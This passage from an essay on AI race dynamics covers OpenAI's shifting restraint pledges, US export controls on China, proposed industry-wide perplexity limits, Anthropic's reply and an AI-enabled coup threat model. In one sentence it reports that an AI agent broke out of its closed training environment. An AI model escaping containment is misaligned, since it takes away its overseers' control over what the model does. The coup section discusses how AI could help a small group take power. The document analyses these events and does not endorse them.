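The insurance theory offers one explanation. In 2018 OpenAI was far behind Google and would have given up little by stepping aside. By 2026 it was one of the leaders, and stepping aside might have meant giving up its chance to win. Another possible explanation is that the promise had become less useful, since helping one of several close rivals would not stop the others from racing.

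The founders continued to fear a single controller after their partnership ended. After an alleged arson attack on his home in April 2026, Altman wrote about the corrupting idea of "being the one to control AGI", as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He proposed sharing the technology so widely that no one would have that control. In August he warned again about control by a few powerful companies. According to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, people took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

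### How the United States has tried to stay ahead of China

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The official reasons for the rules were narrower and concerned China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses.

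Unlike racing, export controls slow the rival instead of speeding up one's own work. They are a mild form of preventive action. The Chinese government could see them as an attempt to fix its future rank. The controls also gave China a strong reason to make its own chips, which could eventually shrink the American lead.

Later American policy was less consistent. In December 2025 President Trump said that the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A government interested only in the largest lead would not have done this. The money was clearly part of the attraction, though supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

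The most explicit official call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was already racing towards AGI. A month later Katzke and Futerman judged that the proposal had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy, and that most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead.

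Since then American leaders have talked more openly about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers to victory. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", though Meta has an interest in recommending measures it would profit from.

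Other AI executives had already presented the contest as one between political systems. Altman argued that democratic AI must prevail over authoritarian AI, as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. That October, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. As in OpenAI's founding plan, the winner would set the terms. Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

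The evidence that China is racing to AGI is weaker than American rhetoric suggests, as Rendall and colleagues also find. China's 2017 plan, the subject of the story that alarmed Musk, aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focused on adoption, with targets of 70 per cent for new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. However, some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly say they want to build AGI, and there could be a secret programme that published plans don't mention.

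In September 2026, the United States announced regular discussions with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. Voice of America reported an American claim that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included it.

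An incident channel could help prevent preemptive attacks by letting each side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. It does little to reduce the motive for preventive attacks, which is the fear of being overtaken. Neither government has agreed to limit what it builds or to protect whichever falls behind.

### Limits offered by companies that are still competing

In 2026 Amodei called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on slowing down. That September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* disclosed how much of the company's research was done by AI, how well people oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its computing power. Anthropic expected these figures to change if laboratories coordinated on pacing, which suggests it was moving faster than it would under an agreement.

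In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala writes that Altman also endorsed outside auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, called for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead. It also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's main goals.

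OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed a way to measure shared limits, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November. The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability *p* to each word or word fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

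perplexity = *e*^loss.

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. This corresponds to a loss of about 2.08. If the laboratories set a limit of 7, no laboratory could train a model with a loss below about 1.95 until the laboratory had shown that it could understand and monitor the model well enough.

A week later Altman and Brockman asked all leading laboratories to accept such limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control, but also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the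 rules.

OpenAI's successive statements have moved away from restraint by one company towards restraint by all.

| Statement | Who would hold back | When | What rivals would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 charter | OpenAI | When a trustworthy rival came close to AGI | Nothing |
| April 2026 principles | OpenAI | While serious problems remained unsolved | Help to solve them |
| November 2026 proposal | Every leading laboratory | At each threshold, until it had shown enough safeguards | Accept the same limits |

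On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, although laboratories rarely share such data. This resembles the small reciprocal steps that Jervis recommends. Kaplan mainly wanted to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI) without human oversight.

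He also argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Because loss is measured before that stage, a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable without changing its score.

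The proposal has some features of political insurance. Desmarais reported in April that Anthropic's valuation had caught up with OpenAI's at $800 billion, so neither company can be confident of winning. A common limit would also stop either from getting far ahead while safety research caught up. Although the limit would protect everyone from a loss of control, it would guarantee nothing to the company that came second.

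A limit on capabilities would protect a follower only if the companies also shared their safety research. Suppose the leader reaches a threshold six months before its rival, and each needs a year to prove that its safeguards work. The leader would still pass the threshold six months before its rival and keep its lead. If the leader shared its safety methods as it developed them, the rival might be ready at the same time.

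The proposal could also give OpenAI an advantage. In September, after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Constantin reports that the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". Common rules would place similar burdens on rivals. Wanting this is self-interested, but it is also how a fair rule works, since without one the most careful company loses ground. Kaplan's reply is similarly ambiguous. His objections to the measure are sound, but a company also has reason to resist a measure that its main competitor chose.

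So far OpenAI has given up very little by making the offer. A greedy company would be as willing as a fearful one to endorse a limit that doesn't specify a number. The companies would reveal more about their intentions by accepting a limit that stopped a model they were about to train.

Rivalry also makes compliance harder to check. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. This protects Anthropic's lead and may also slow the race, but other companies would have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see.

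A law could solve part of the problem. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei called for legislation that would place outside evaluators inside laboratories and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). American courts could enforce it against American companies, which might otherwise fear that agreeing to hold back would break competition law. The legislation would not bind Chinese companies, so the fear of being overtaken from abroad would remain.

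### Taking control at home to stop someone else

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could help a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems might do the work of both. People who believe this have reason to worry about who will control the most powerful systems, and they could use their fear of another group's coup to justify their own.

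The argument would be hard to refute, because real plotters hide their plans. A president could claim that a company was becoming too powerful to leave independent, and the company's leaders could say the same about the president. Some of these claims would be sincere and others would be excuses. OpenAI's founders faced a small version of this problem in 2017. They all feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, but Brockman and Sutskever said this did not justify giving Musk absolute control.

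Governments and AI companies have already fought over who decides how AI may be used. Desmarais reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the military on 28 February, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in response. There is no evidence that either side feared a coup, but the episode shows that one company can do little to limit a government's use of AI if the government can buy from a competitor.
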